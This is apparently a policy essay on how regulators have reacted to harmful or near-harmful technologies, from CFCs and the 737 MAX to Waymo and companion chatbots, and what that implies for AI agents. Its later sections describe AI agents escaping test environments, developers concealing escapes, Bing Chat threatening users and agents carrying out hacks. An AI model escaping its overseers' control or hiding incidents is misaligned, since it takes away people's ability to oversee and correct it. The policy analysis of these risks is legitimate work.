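Earlier harm from other causes also helped several of these campaigns. The Red Cross illustrated its brochure on lasers with images of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, and mad cow disease made Europeans more likely to distrust new foods. People may support restricting a technology before it does harm if it reminds them of something that did.

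### Were these cases too easy?

A sceptic could object that governments restricted these technologies early because they had little to lose, and the objection is strong for human cloning and blinding lasers. Scharre and Lamberth think a weapon's military value matters most in whether countries will give it up, and note that many successful bans cover weapons that were not very effective. They cite poison gas as an exception. It is useful, if only because it forces the enemy to fight in masks, yet most armies have refrained from using it, partly for fear of retaliation. CFCs are a better exception for civilian technology because they were profitable and used in millions of homes. Autonomous AI agents are also profitable and already in use, so the ozone case is probably the closest guide to restricting them. The ozone treaty came 13 years after the hypothesis that CFCs damage the ozone layer.

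Some of the restrictions may also have been mistakes. Recombinant DNA turned out to pose no unique danger, and in 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no evidence that approved genetically modified foods were less safe than other foods. The laser ban has critics too. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* finds it odd that the law forbids lasers that blind soldiers but allows lasers that burn them. An earlier Just Security post argues that medical progress is weakening one reason for the ban, that laser blindness is incurable.

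Walters argues that nobody in 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the risks of gene splicing, and a precaution can be reasonable even if the danger turns out not to exist. How quickly people can correct the precaution matters more than whether the danger was real. The DNA guidelines were corrigible in Collingridge's sense, since NIH could amend them without a vote in Congress. But Walters says they lacked a clear procedure for revision, which made the early changes slower than they should have been.

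Limits adopted without visible harm may also be hard to keep, because people can forget why they exist. The DNA rules lasted about six years and the European halt on crops about five. But NIH loosened its rules because experience showed the work was safe, not because the rules had become inconvenient. Limits that follow visible harm can weaken too. Several eastern European countries have taken or considered steps to leave the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Law and LAWS*, although those weapons have injured many thousands of people.

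The ozone treaty became stricter over time, perhaps partly because the danger it addressed stayed visible. The ozone hole still opens over Antarctica every year, and scientists measure it.

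## What did regulators do when automated systems hurt people?

Trading programs, flight controls and self-driving cars acted without step-by-step human approval well before AI agents did, and all have had public failures. Regulators usually responded within days or weeks, because they already had power over the market, the aircraft or the cars. They mostly restricted one company or one product and left the rest of the technology alone.

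| Event | Harm | First binding response | Delay | Who had to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | Share prices collapsed, then largely recovered | Pauses in trading of single shares | 5 weeks | All traders, for minutes at a time |
| Uber, 18 March 2018 | 1 death | Arizona suspended Uber's tests | 8 days | One company |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 29 October 2018 | 189 deaths | New instructions for pilots | 9 days | Nobody |
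| Boeing 737 MAX, 10 March 2019 | 157 deaths | Grounding | 1 day in China, 3 in the US | One aircraft model |
| Cruise, 2 October 2023 | 1 serious injury | California suspended driverless permits | 22 days | One company |
| Waymo, 5 November 2026 | None | California closed its freeways to driverless Waymos | 6 days | One company, on one type of road |

### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points, much of it within minutes, and soon regained most of the loss. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly sold for one cent. The two federal agencies that oversee the markets traced the fall to a fund that had set a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts. The program adjusted its pace to the volume of trading, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought some of these contracts and quickly resold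 them to each other, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster.

Since the crash of 1987, American exchanges had used circuit breakers, which halt all trading after a very large fall. This fall was too small to trigger them. On 10 June 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission approved a version for individual shares. If the price of a large company's share moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in that share would stop for five minutes.

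The agencies did not publish their explanation of the crash until the end of September. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to it by placing orders he meant to cancel. Regulators could act before anyone had settled the cause because a trading pause works the same way whatever moves the price and applies to human and automated orders alike. A five-minute pause also does most investors no harm.

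### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The software relied on a single sensor, and the pilots' manual did not explain it. On 29 October 2018, false readings set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual but let the aircraft keep flying. In December, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet.

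An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China and Indonesia grounded the model the next day. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March, while the US Federal Aviation Administration still said it saw no basis for doing so. Canada and the United States grounded the model on 13 March, citing new satellite data that showed similarities between the Ethiopian flight and the Lion Air 737 MAX flight that had crashed in October 2018.

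The FAA had certified the aircraft and let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, so grounding it would cast doubt on the agency's own judgement. That may be why the FAA was among the last to act. China acted quickly, but safety may not have been its only motive, because it was in a trade dispute with the United States. After the first crash, Boeing could attribute the accident to the airline's maintenance and pilots. A second crash at another airline made that explanation much harder to believe.

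The American grounding lasted 20 months, and in December 2020 Congress tightened the rules for certifying aircraft. Other aircraft with automated flight controls kept flying. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The FAA had let the aircraft return to service by then, so this concealment cannot have caused the grounding.

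### Uber and Cruise

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in an emergency and had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to intervene, but she was looking down towards her phone.

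That same month, Governor Doug Ducey had opened Arizona's roads to cars with nobody at the wheel. Eight days after the crash, he suspended Uber's tests, calling the crash an "unquestionable failure" to put safety first, as Fortune (2018) reported. In his letter, he also called the police video of the crash "disturbing and alarming", according to The Express Tribune. The order had little immediate effect on Uber because the company had already stopped testing everywhere. Ducey did not withdraw the permission for driverless cars, and Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

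Federal regulators moved far more slowly. The NTSB, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, wanted companies to submit safety plans for federal review before testing on public roads, a requirement close to a licence. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can make rules, had only ordered companies to report crashes by June 2021, more than three years after Herzberg's death. It eased that order in 2025 so that companies would "spend less time on unnecessary process", as its chief counsel said in FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025).

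On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise did not show this second movement to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV learned of it only from another government agency, according to the suspension order quoted in PowerNation's *California Suspends Cruise Robotaxis Claiming GM “Misrepresented” The Autonomous Cars’ Safety* (2023).

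On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with no end date. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, and Waymo's robotaxis kept carrying passengers in the same city. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four legal grounds, of which one is misrepresentation and the others concern danger to the public. The timing suggests that concealment counted for more than the injury, because the DMV let Cruise continue after the accident and acted only after learning what the company had left out. But Cruise had withheld the most alarming fact about its car, that it could start moving again with a person trapped underneath, so the DMV might have suspended the permits just as quickly if Cruise had disclosed everything on the first day. The concealment at least made the company's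 other assurances hard to rely on, which matters when most of the evidence about a system comes from its maker.

### Waymo's expansion

The robotaxi company Waymo kept growing in 2025 despite repeated errors. In a November letter, schools in Austin, Texas, asked it to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, because its cars kept illegally passing stopped school buses. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). A day after the schools' letter, California's DMV approved a large expansion of Waymo's territory in California.

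Local politicians objected to Waymo's growth. In an interview for Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, State Senator Dave Cortese said Waymo was "risking the ultimate tragedy". The company's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, believed society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies were open about safety.

Human supervision did not always help. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin, and its software prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. That month another Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Federal agencies investigated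 both incidents but did not take the cars off the road.

California restricted Waymo over incidents that hurt nobody. After several of its cars drove into closed freeway lanes in May 2026, the company paused freeway rides, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles to update their software and resumed the rides in July. On 5 November three Waymos entered a construction zone near San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic, and a video of it spread widely. On 11 November the DMV barred driverless Waymos from every freeway in the state as an "imminent hazard", according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026).

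The freeway ban comes close to a restriction before serious harm, but the DMV did not act on a forecast alone. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV's statement stressed that the incursions into construction zones had recurred after Waymo's corrections. The video may have hurried the decision, although the DMV based its finding of an imminent hazard on the danger to construction workers. No report suggests that Waymo had concealed anything, so a regulator can evidently restrict a company for repeated failures even when the company is open about them.

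Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that rules adopted in April 2026 let California's DMV impose targeted limits on a driverless fleet. Waymo could therefore keep operating on ordinary streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week. It also suspended freeway rides in other states, which California had no power to require.

Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Residents are more likely to notice the number of crashes than the rate. AI agents could also seem to be getting worse as they spread, with more failures in the news each year even if each agent becomes more reliable.

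### How safe automated cars have to be

Most people say they would not ride in an automated car that was only slightly safer than a human driver. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) tested this in three studies with 4,566 Americans. In the first study, 1,745 people chose the minimum safety they would need before accepting a ride, on a scale from 0 (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100 (no accidents). Half of them imagined a self-driving car and half a human driver with a known safety record. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. At high levels of safety, more people would accept the human driver than an equally safe self-driving car.

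People's opinion of their own driving partly explained how safe they wanted the car to be. The median respondent thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and people who rated themselves more highly wanted a safer car. On the first scale, no one could rate themselves worse than average, so the second study asked 896 people to rank themselves among all American drivers. The median respondent ranked themselves safer than 76% of drivers, and the other results were similar.

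In the third study, Shariff and colleagues told half of 1,925 online participants that most people overrate themselves. That half ranked themselves about 12 points lower and required less safety from human drivers, but their requirement for self-driving cars hardly changed. Participants overall wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers on average, and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

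The researchers call such demands potentially unrealistic, but about one driver in five is, by definition, safer than 79% of drivers, so the average demand is not extreme. The participants were also deciding whether to ride themselves, and someone who would never ride in a robotaxi might still let other people use one.

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu showed 499 people in Tianjin, China, traffic risks of different sizes and asked how acceptable each was, for either human-driven or self-driving cars. According to CleanTechnica's *Autonomous Cars* (2018), they found that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars to be accepted, which means causing 75% to 80% fewer deaths. One of the researchers cautioned that a single survey was not conclusive.

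Waymo claims its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). If that figure is right and holds for deaths too, the cars already exceed the standard set in Tianjin. Yet most Americans polled in February 2026 said they would be uncomfortable in a driverless car. They may not know or believe the company's figures, or they may worry about strange errors, such as driving into a closed lane, even if the cars are safer on average.

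A wide safety margin can also be a sensible response to poor evidence. In Science News' *When it comes to self-driving cars, what's safe enough?*, the engineer Philip Koopman argues that automated cars should be perhaps ten times as safe as the average human driver before release, because simulations leave out situations that nobody thought of. The opposing argument is that more people would die in the meantime. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated that allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers would save hundreds of thousands more American lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect. That estimate assumes people would use the cars, which the first study gives reason to doubt.

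### Who gets the blame

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether people judge machines more harshly than humans for the same mistake. In *Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers in otherwise identical stories about breaking traffic rules for a good reason, such as crossing a solid line to let an ambulance pass. An earlier study, *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, found the same in five of six accident scenarios and the reverse in the sixth. But in *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham found no such difference in two studies of humans and machines that violated norms in driving, medicine and war.

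Studies also conflict on whom people blame when a person and a machine share control. *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes research in which participants blamed the human more than the machine when both had made mistakes. *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, from the Society for Risk Analysis, reports a 2021 study in which participants blamed the automation and its manufacturer more. Arizona prosecutors also focused on the human after Herzberg's death, charging Uber's operator and bringing no criminal case against the company.

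A fully automated car has no driver to blame for a crash. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 people put most of the blame for fully automated crashes on the manufacturer and the government, and they blamed the government more when the outcome was severe. This gives officials a reason to act quickly after a bad crash and some reason to prevent one. Courts may add to the pressure on companies, since Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) found that judges rated identical injuries as more serious when an automated car had caused them.

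### Chatbots, deepfakes and identifiable victims

Some AI systems have caused visible harm without acting on their own. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a companion chatbot, a program designed to act as a friend or partner. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued its maker, Character.AI, that October and campaigned for legislation. In October 2025 California adopted SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine.

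Newsom signed that law and on the same day vetoed a stricter bill, which would have kept minors from using any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He thought the bill might amount to a complete ban for teenagers. Later that month Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s, which went further than the state had required. The company may have been trying to limit its liability after several lawsuits.

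A ban on sexual deepfakes, fake images that show real people naked or in sexual acts, met much less resistance. In October 2023 a classmate made deepfakes of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and her family spent months trying to get them taken down. She later campaigned for the Take It Down Act, which the House of Representatives passed in April 2025 by 409 votes to 2. The act makes it a crime to publish such images without consent, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

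In January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to alter photographs of women and children on a large scale to make them appear undressed. Within days, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the entire product, but only until its owner offered safeguards. In February, Britain brought into force a ban on creating such images of adults without consent.

People respond more strongly to a known person than to a statistic, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. Setzer's and Berry's cases fit this pattern, because legislators could hear from Garcia, who had lost a child, and Berry, who had been humiliated at school. But Herzberg was identifiable too, and the federal government responded to her death with a reporting rule three years later. Her husband and daughter settled with Uber within two weeks, whereas Garcia and Berry kept their cases before the public.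 Opposition to regulation also mattered, since few politicians would defend sexual deepfakes of teenagers, while companies and state governments wanted self-driving cars and could argue that the cars would save lives.

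## Do warning shots alarm people or reassure them?

Megan Garcia and Elliston Berry could tell legislators what AI had done to their families. A warning shot that hurts nobody leaves no victims to testify, and people may see it as a sign of danger or as proof that things are under control. Researchers have studied why people react one way or the other, mostly in the context of hurricanes and space missions.

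### Experiments on near misses

Dillon and Tinsley argued in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) that organisations learn from obvious failures but tend to count near misses as successes. In one experiment, students and NASA staff rated the manager of a space project. Some read that the mission had succeeded, some that it had failed, and some that only luck had saved it. The lucky manager got about the same ratings as the successful one, and better ratings than the one whose mission failed.

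In another experiment, students directed the daily operations of a robotic rover exploring a planet and received payoffs based on their results. They saw data on past failures and estimates of wheel damage. One group also read a paragraph about near misses, and that group made riskier choices. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel, and conclude that reading about near misses made students feel safer.

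Experts react to near misses as the public does. In *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011), members of the public and specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters chose how much insurance to buy and whether to evacuate. According to a press release on Newswise, people in both groups who had experienced a near miss bought less insurance, sometimes none, and were less willing to leave when another hurricane threatened. A legislature that relies on expert advisers might therefore still be reassured by a near miss.

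Near misses can make people more or less careful, depending on how they interpret them. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. For example, if a storm brings down a tree beside a house, the owner may conclude that the house is in a safe spot, or that a slightly different wind would have brought the tree down on it.

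In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls a near miss "resilient" if it reassures people because the system seems to have held, and "vulnerable" if it alarms them. Visible damage can make a near miss more alarming. In a later hurricane experiment, people who read about an earlier near miss without damage were less likely to protect themselves than people who read about one with obvious damage or about no near miss at all. Reading about the near miss without damage made people more optimistic but didn't change their general appetite for risk.

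The facts that people hear about an AI incident could therefore matter as much as the incident itself. The developer is usually the first to describe it. If the developer announces that an agent got out of its test environment but took nothing, people will probably be reassured. They might react differently if they heard that, in the same incident, the agent had a hospital's passwords when an engineer happened to notice it.

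### From individuals to legislatures

Most participants in these studies judged imagined situations on their own behalf, while legislators decide about real ones on behalf of others. Reinhardt's *Imagining Worse than Reality* compared survey respondents with people who had evacuated from actual hurricanes and found that imagined disasters provoke stronger reactions. Near misses may therefore have less effect in real life than in experiments. But the effect does not seem limited to imagined situations, since players in a betting experiment with real stakes also took more risks after narrowly avoiding a loss.

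BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes research by Peter Madsen, a business professor, on two decades of unmanned NASA flights. NASA was less likely to report near misses when its safety climate was poor. Reporting improved when the agency put safety ahead of other goals and stressed the project's significance. An AI developer racing a competitor might likewise record an AI's escape as a minor fault, in which case legislators would not hear of it.

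Tinsley writes that many man-made disasters, and perhaps most, follow near misses from which organisations could have learned. These warnings are easier to see after a disaster, when investigators search the records for them. Hardly anyone reviews the near misses that led to nothing, so nobody knows what share of them deserved alarm.

Governments can apparently count narrow escapes as successes too. In *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), Lewis and Pelopidas examine occasions when countries came close to using nuclear weapons. They observe that people, particularly in nuclear-armed countries, commonly see the decades since 1945 as a success. Governments with nuclear weapons have another reason to think so, since they would otherwise have to explain why they keep them.

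Members of a legislature argue with each other, and Dillon considers it an open question which view prevails when some members of a group have had a reassuring near miss and others an alarming one. Reassured members have the easier task in most legislatures, because they only need to stop a bill, while alarmed members need a majority to pass one. The experiments are probably a fair guide to how individual members first react to an incident, but not to how they will vote months later, after hearings and lobbying.

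### When both reactions are reasonable

It can be reasonable to feel safer after a near miss. Suppose an AI agent escapes from its developer's test computers but does no harm. The escape is evidence that agents get out more often than people thought. It is also evidence that safeguards elsewhere, such as the security of other companies' networks, can keep an escape from becoming a disaster. A calculation with invented numbers shows how these two pieces of evidence combine.

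Imagine a government that is uncertain about two things:

- Escapes may be rare, with a 1% chance of one each year, or common, with a 50% chance. The government gives "rare" a probability of 90% and "common" 10%.
- Safeguards may be sturdy, so that 1% of escapes end in disaster, or fragile, so that 50% do. The government gives each a probability of 50%.

The government assumes that there is at most one escape a year, and that the two unknowns are independent, so learning how often agents escape tells it nothing about the safeguards. Its estimates before anything happens are:

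- Chance of an escape this year: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%
- Chance that an escape ends in disaster: 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 50% = 25.5%
- Chance of a disaster this year: 5.9% × 25.5% ≈ 1.5%

Then an agent escapes and does no harm. The government revises its beliefs using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each possibility by how likely the event would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

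- Belief that escapes are common: (0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 85%, up from 10%
- Belief that safeguards are fragile: (0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 34%, down from 50%

With these new beliefs, the chance of an escape next year is about 42.5%, and the chance that an escape ends in disaster is about 17.4%. Multiplying them gives a yearly risk of disaster of about 7.4%, roughly five times the original estimate. The government trusts the safeguards more than before but still has good reason to be more worried, because the chance of an escape rose about sevenfold while the chance that an escape ends in disaster fell by only a third.

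The harmless escape alarms the government only because it is a surprise. If the government had known from the start that escapes were common, it would have learned only about the safeguards from this one, and its estimate would have fallen from about 12.8% to 8.7%. Further harmless escapes are reassuring for the same reason. The table continues the example with one harmless escape each year.

| Harmless escapes so far | Belief that safeguards are fragile | Chance of an escape next year | Risk of disaster next year |
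|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.9% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 34% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 20% | 49.8% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 11% | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 6% | 50.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 3% | 50.0% | 1.3% |

After five harmless escapes, the government is slightly less worried than it was before the first. On these numbers, the best time to persuade a careful government to act is just after the first escape.

But the table assumes that the agents and the safeguards stay the same for five years. If agents become more capable each year, a network that stopped an old agent may not stop a new one, and the record of harmless escapes is much weaker evidence that the safeguards work. The two unknowns may also be connected. A careless industry could have both frequent escapes and weak safeguards, in which case an escape should make the government more suspicious of the safeguards as well.

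If the developer hid the first escape, the government would think the year had passed without incident and lower its estimate from 1.5% to about 0.9%, when the full facts would have raised it to 7.4%. Requiring developers to report harmless incidents could correct this error.

### Will a warning wake governments up?

Many people who worry about advanced AI expect a small disaster or a bad scare to make governments take the risk seriously. An alarming event can overcome denial, which arguments seldom do. Everyone also learns of it at about the same time, so a politician who raises the subject no longer risks seeming eccentric. It could also increase salience, which is what the issue most lacks. ChatGPT's release in 2022 had some of this effect, setting off a burst of policymaking, although few of the measures lasted.

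Sceptics answer that people see an event and then have to decide whether it was a warning shot. When Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, some took this as an early sign of AI that turns on people, but others saw a bug that Microsoft could patch, and many found it funny. The chatbot had no way to carry out its threats. Early misbehaviour will often look like a harmless bug or a joke, because systems too weak to do damage tend to be clumsy as well. Someone who promises to take the risk seriously after a warning shot can then dismiss every incident because nothing bad happened.

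This is a good objection to relying on warnings, but it does not show that they never work. California's DMV barred driverless Waymos from freeways before they had hurt anyone there. Because the DMV already had the power to do so, the example gives less reason to expect lawmakers to pass new laws in time.

### Preparing people beforehand

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development argue against relying on a warning shot, because even a disaster will be misunderstood unless people know beforehand what it would mean. In one of their scenarios, an AI system that controls equipment in intensive care units decides that several thousand patients would be better off dead. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update, while lawyers look for explanations that protect the hospitals. By the time investigators find the cause, most of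 the public has settled on another explanation or lost interest.

The campaigners think an event works as a warning when it contradicts something people already believed. One of them knew the argument that computers could never converse like people without hand-written rules of grammar. When ChatGPT, trained on text, did so without such rules, he or she concluded that dangerous AI was much closer than expected, and within months had left a job in another field to work on the problem. Someone who didn't know the argument might have seen only a clever program. The campaigners therefore want to teach the public a general view of AI risk. They are wary of relying on specific scenarios, because people who expect one disaster may not recognise a different one.

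Fewer people may need preparing than this implies. The elixir poisonings of 1937 helped pass a drug bill that the public had hardly followed. Teaching millions of people about AI may matter less than having a draft law and a few dozen people who can explain it to a committee. But the poisoned medicine was easy to identify, and the public may need more preparation if the cause is as hard to trace as in the hospital scenario.

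Preparation could also teach people to see danger in any AI incident, a risk its supporters tend to overlook. People's alarm would then reflect what they were taught more than what happened. Opponents will say so, and will sometimes be right. Campaigners would be more credible if they said in advance which events would make them more or less worried.

Others think small accidents are valuable mainly for what engineers can learn from them, rather than for any political will they create. Air crash investigators find out in detail how an aircraft failed, and their findings make later aircraft safer whether or not the public is frightened. This argument is strong where someone has the authority to investigate and order changes, but weaker for AI incidents that the developer investigates alone and can keep secret.

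### Eight conditions for a warning that works

In 2026, analysts who favour an immediate halt to work on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human abilities) set out eight conditions for a warning shot to lead to effective action against the danger from superintelligence.

| Condition | What it requires | How an event could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event has a realistic chance of happening | It depends on abilities that AI may not gain |
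| Timely | It comes while governments can still prevent the larger danger | A severe pandemic keeps governments busy while AI development goes on |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression on people | A cyberattack cuts off power in a distant country for a few hours |
| Sudden | It happens, or its effects appear, within a short time | Armed police robots spread from city to city over ten years |
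| Unexpected | It goes well beyond what people thought plausible | Films and experts have predicted it for decades |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did | Nobody can establish where a new virus came from |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | People want more AI to protect them |
| Available response | Well-placed advocates have a policy ready, and easier measures have visibly failed | Governments pick an easy policy that does little |

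The analysts graded several possible events against all of these conditions except the last, which depends more on political groundwork than on the event. A pandemic caused with AI's help would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but investigators might never prove that AI was involved. AI companies do not always keep the relevant conversations, and an attacker could spread questions over several accounts and models. Even with proof, there might be little backlash against AI, because doctors would probably be using it to fight the disease.

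A cyberattack on essential services would make an impression if it disrupted daily life. In 2021 criminals broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. Although they never touched the pipeline's controls, the company shut it down and paid a $4.4 million ransom, and drivers queued for petrol. By contrast, a 2015 attack that cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours made little lasting impression outside the security field. But a cyberattack would now surprise few people, and they might blame a foreign government or a criminal gang before they blamed AI. After an attack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, nobody immediately confirmed whether AI had played a part.

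The analysts conclude that quite possibly no warning shot will produce an adequate response, and that governments should act on the evidence they already have. The eight conditions are a useful checklist of what can go wrong, but they look too strict as requirements. Governments agreed to limit CFCs even though the ozone hole was neither visceral nor sudden in the analysts' sense.

The analysts could fairly answer that those limits were only partial at first, while they want a whole line of research to stop. The conditions may be about right for that goal, but governments have adopted weaker measures, such as reporting duties, after events that would not meet several of the conditions.

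A single event doesn't have to meet all the conditions, because a response can build up over several small incidents. The research on floods and the gradual tightening of the ozone treaty both support this. For example, an escape might show that agents can break into other companies' computers, a theft the following year might give the danger an identifiable victim, and a third incident might then happen while a bill is before the legislature.

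The analysts accept that progress might come in steps like these, but ask whether there is time for them. A weak law passed after the first incident may also satisfy legislators and make them less willing to revisit the issue after the next one.

### Getting used to alarms

A series of small events can also make people stop noticing. The analysts call this "frog boiling", after the story of a frog that stays in slowly heating water. Each event is only a little worse than the one before, so none seems to call for action. Ukraine's use of armed robots has followed this pattern. In April 2026, Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines, which would have been astonishing ten years earlier, but the press mostly treated such assaults as defence industry news.

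Something similar happens inside organisations, where sociologists call it the normalisation of deviance. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded, engineers had found damage to the seals in the booster rockets after earlier shuttle flights. Because the shuttles had returned each time, managers came to accept the damage as normal. The table of harmless escapes shows why this is tempting. Growing confidence is reasonable if conditions stay the same, but Challenger's last launch took place in unusually cold weather.

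A false alarm is a warning of danger that never arrives, unlike a near miss, in which something dangerous does happen. The Center for Advanced Hindsight's *The Psychology of Riding it Out* cites research by Simmons and Sutter in which people who often received disaster warnings grew used to false ones. It gives the example of Hurricane Irma, which forecasters expected to hit Miami as a storm of the highest category. The city got winds closer to category 2 and only minor flooding.

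False alarms do not always make people ignore later warnings, however. In 1996 many South Carolina residents evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which then hit North Carolina instead. Dillon describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter that looked for a "cry wolf" effect when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. They found none, and the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions about whether to leave for Fran.

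Warnings about AI may be easier to discredit than hurricane warnings. Everyone can see where a hurricane went, and people on the coast know from experience that others will come. There is no such record for AI disasters, so when a forecast doesn't come true, people cannot tell whether it was reasonable. If a campaigner predicts a catastrophe by a certain year and it doesn't happen, opponents can cite that against every later warning.

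### Warnings that speed AI up

An incident can also lead governments and companies to build more AI. In 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its coding agent to carry out most of a hacking operation autonomously. It argued that developers should continue to build such models because the abilities that make them useful to attackers also make them crucial to defenders. A hospital that has been attacked by an AI agent may well agree and buy one to guard its network.

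The argument has some merit, because a defender who finds and repairs weak points first may prevent the attack. It also suits companies that sell to both worried and reckless customers. It would become less convincing if attacks kept succeeding despite AI defences, and people might eventually prefer having fewer capable agents to having agents attack and defend against each other.

Rivalry between countries is harder to overcome. If one air force showed that a drone running software written by AI could beat ten ordinary drones, other governments would see a danger, but each would naturally respond by getting the same software. Armies also want such machines to protect their soldiers. Ukraine's general staff credits robots with reducing its casualties by up to 30%, and a country that sees machines destroyed in place of its soldiers will want more of them.

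If a foreign power used AI agents to attack American infrastructure, Americans would probably direct most of their anger at that country. Congress might spend more on AI for defence and see limits on American developers as helping the enemy. Chernobyl led governments to agree on treaties across the Cold War divide, but it was an accident rather than an attack, and it happened in the country that suffered most from it.

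A legislature can still combine defence with restriction. After an attack, it could pay for agents that protect power stations and also require a person to approve anything those agents do to the controls.

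## What limits on AI were adopted before the incidents of July 2026?

Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models, announced on 16 July 2026 that intruders had broken into its systems. The intruders turned out to be AI agents. By then the European Union and three American states had passed laws on advanced AI, although no general-purpose AI agent had yet caused serious harm. Most of these laws require companies to disclose what they are doing, and only a few provisions limit what AI may do.

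| Measure | Final decision | Applies from | Highest response on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU bans on certain uses | Adopted June 2024 | 2 February 2025 | Ban on a use |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Adopted June 2024 | 2 August 2025, enforceable a year later | Incident reporting, plus a power to withdraw models |
| EU human-oversight duty | Adopted June 2024 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Human approval, but only for identifying people |
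| California SB 1047 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Never | Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk |
| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Incident reporting |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Incident reporting |
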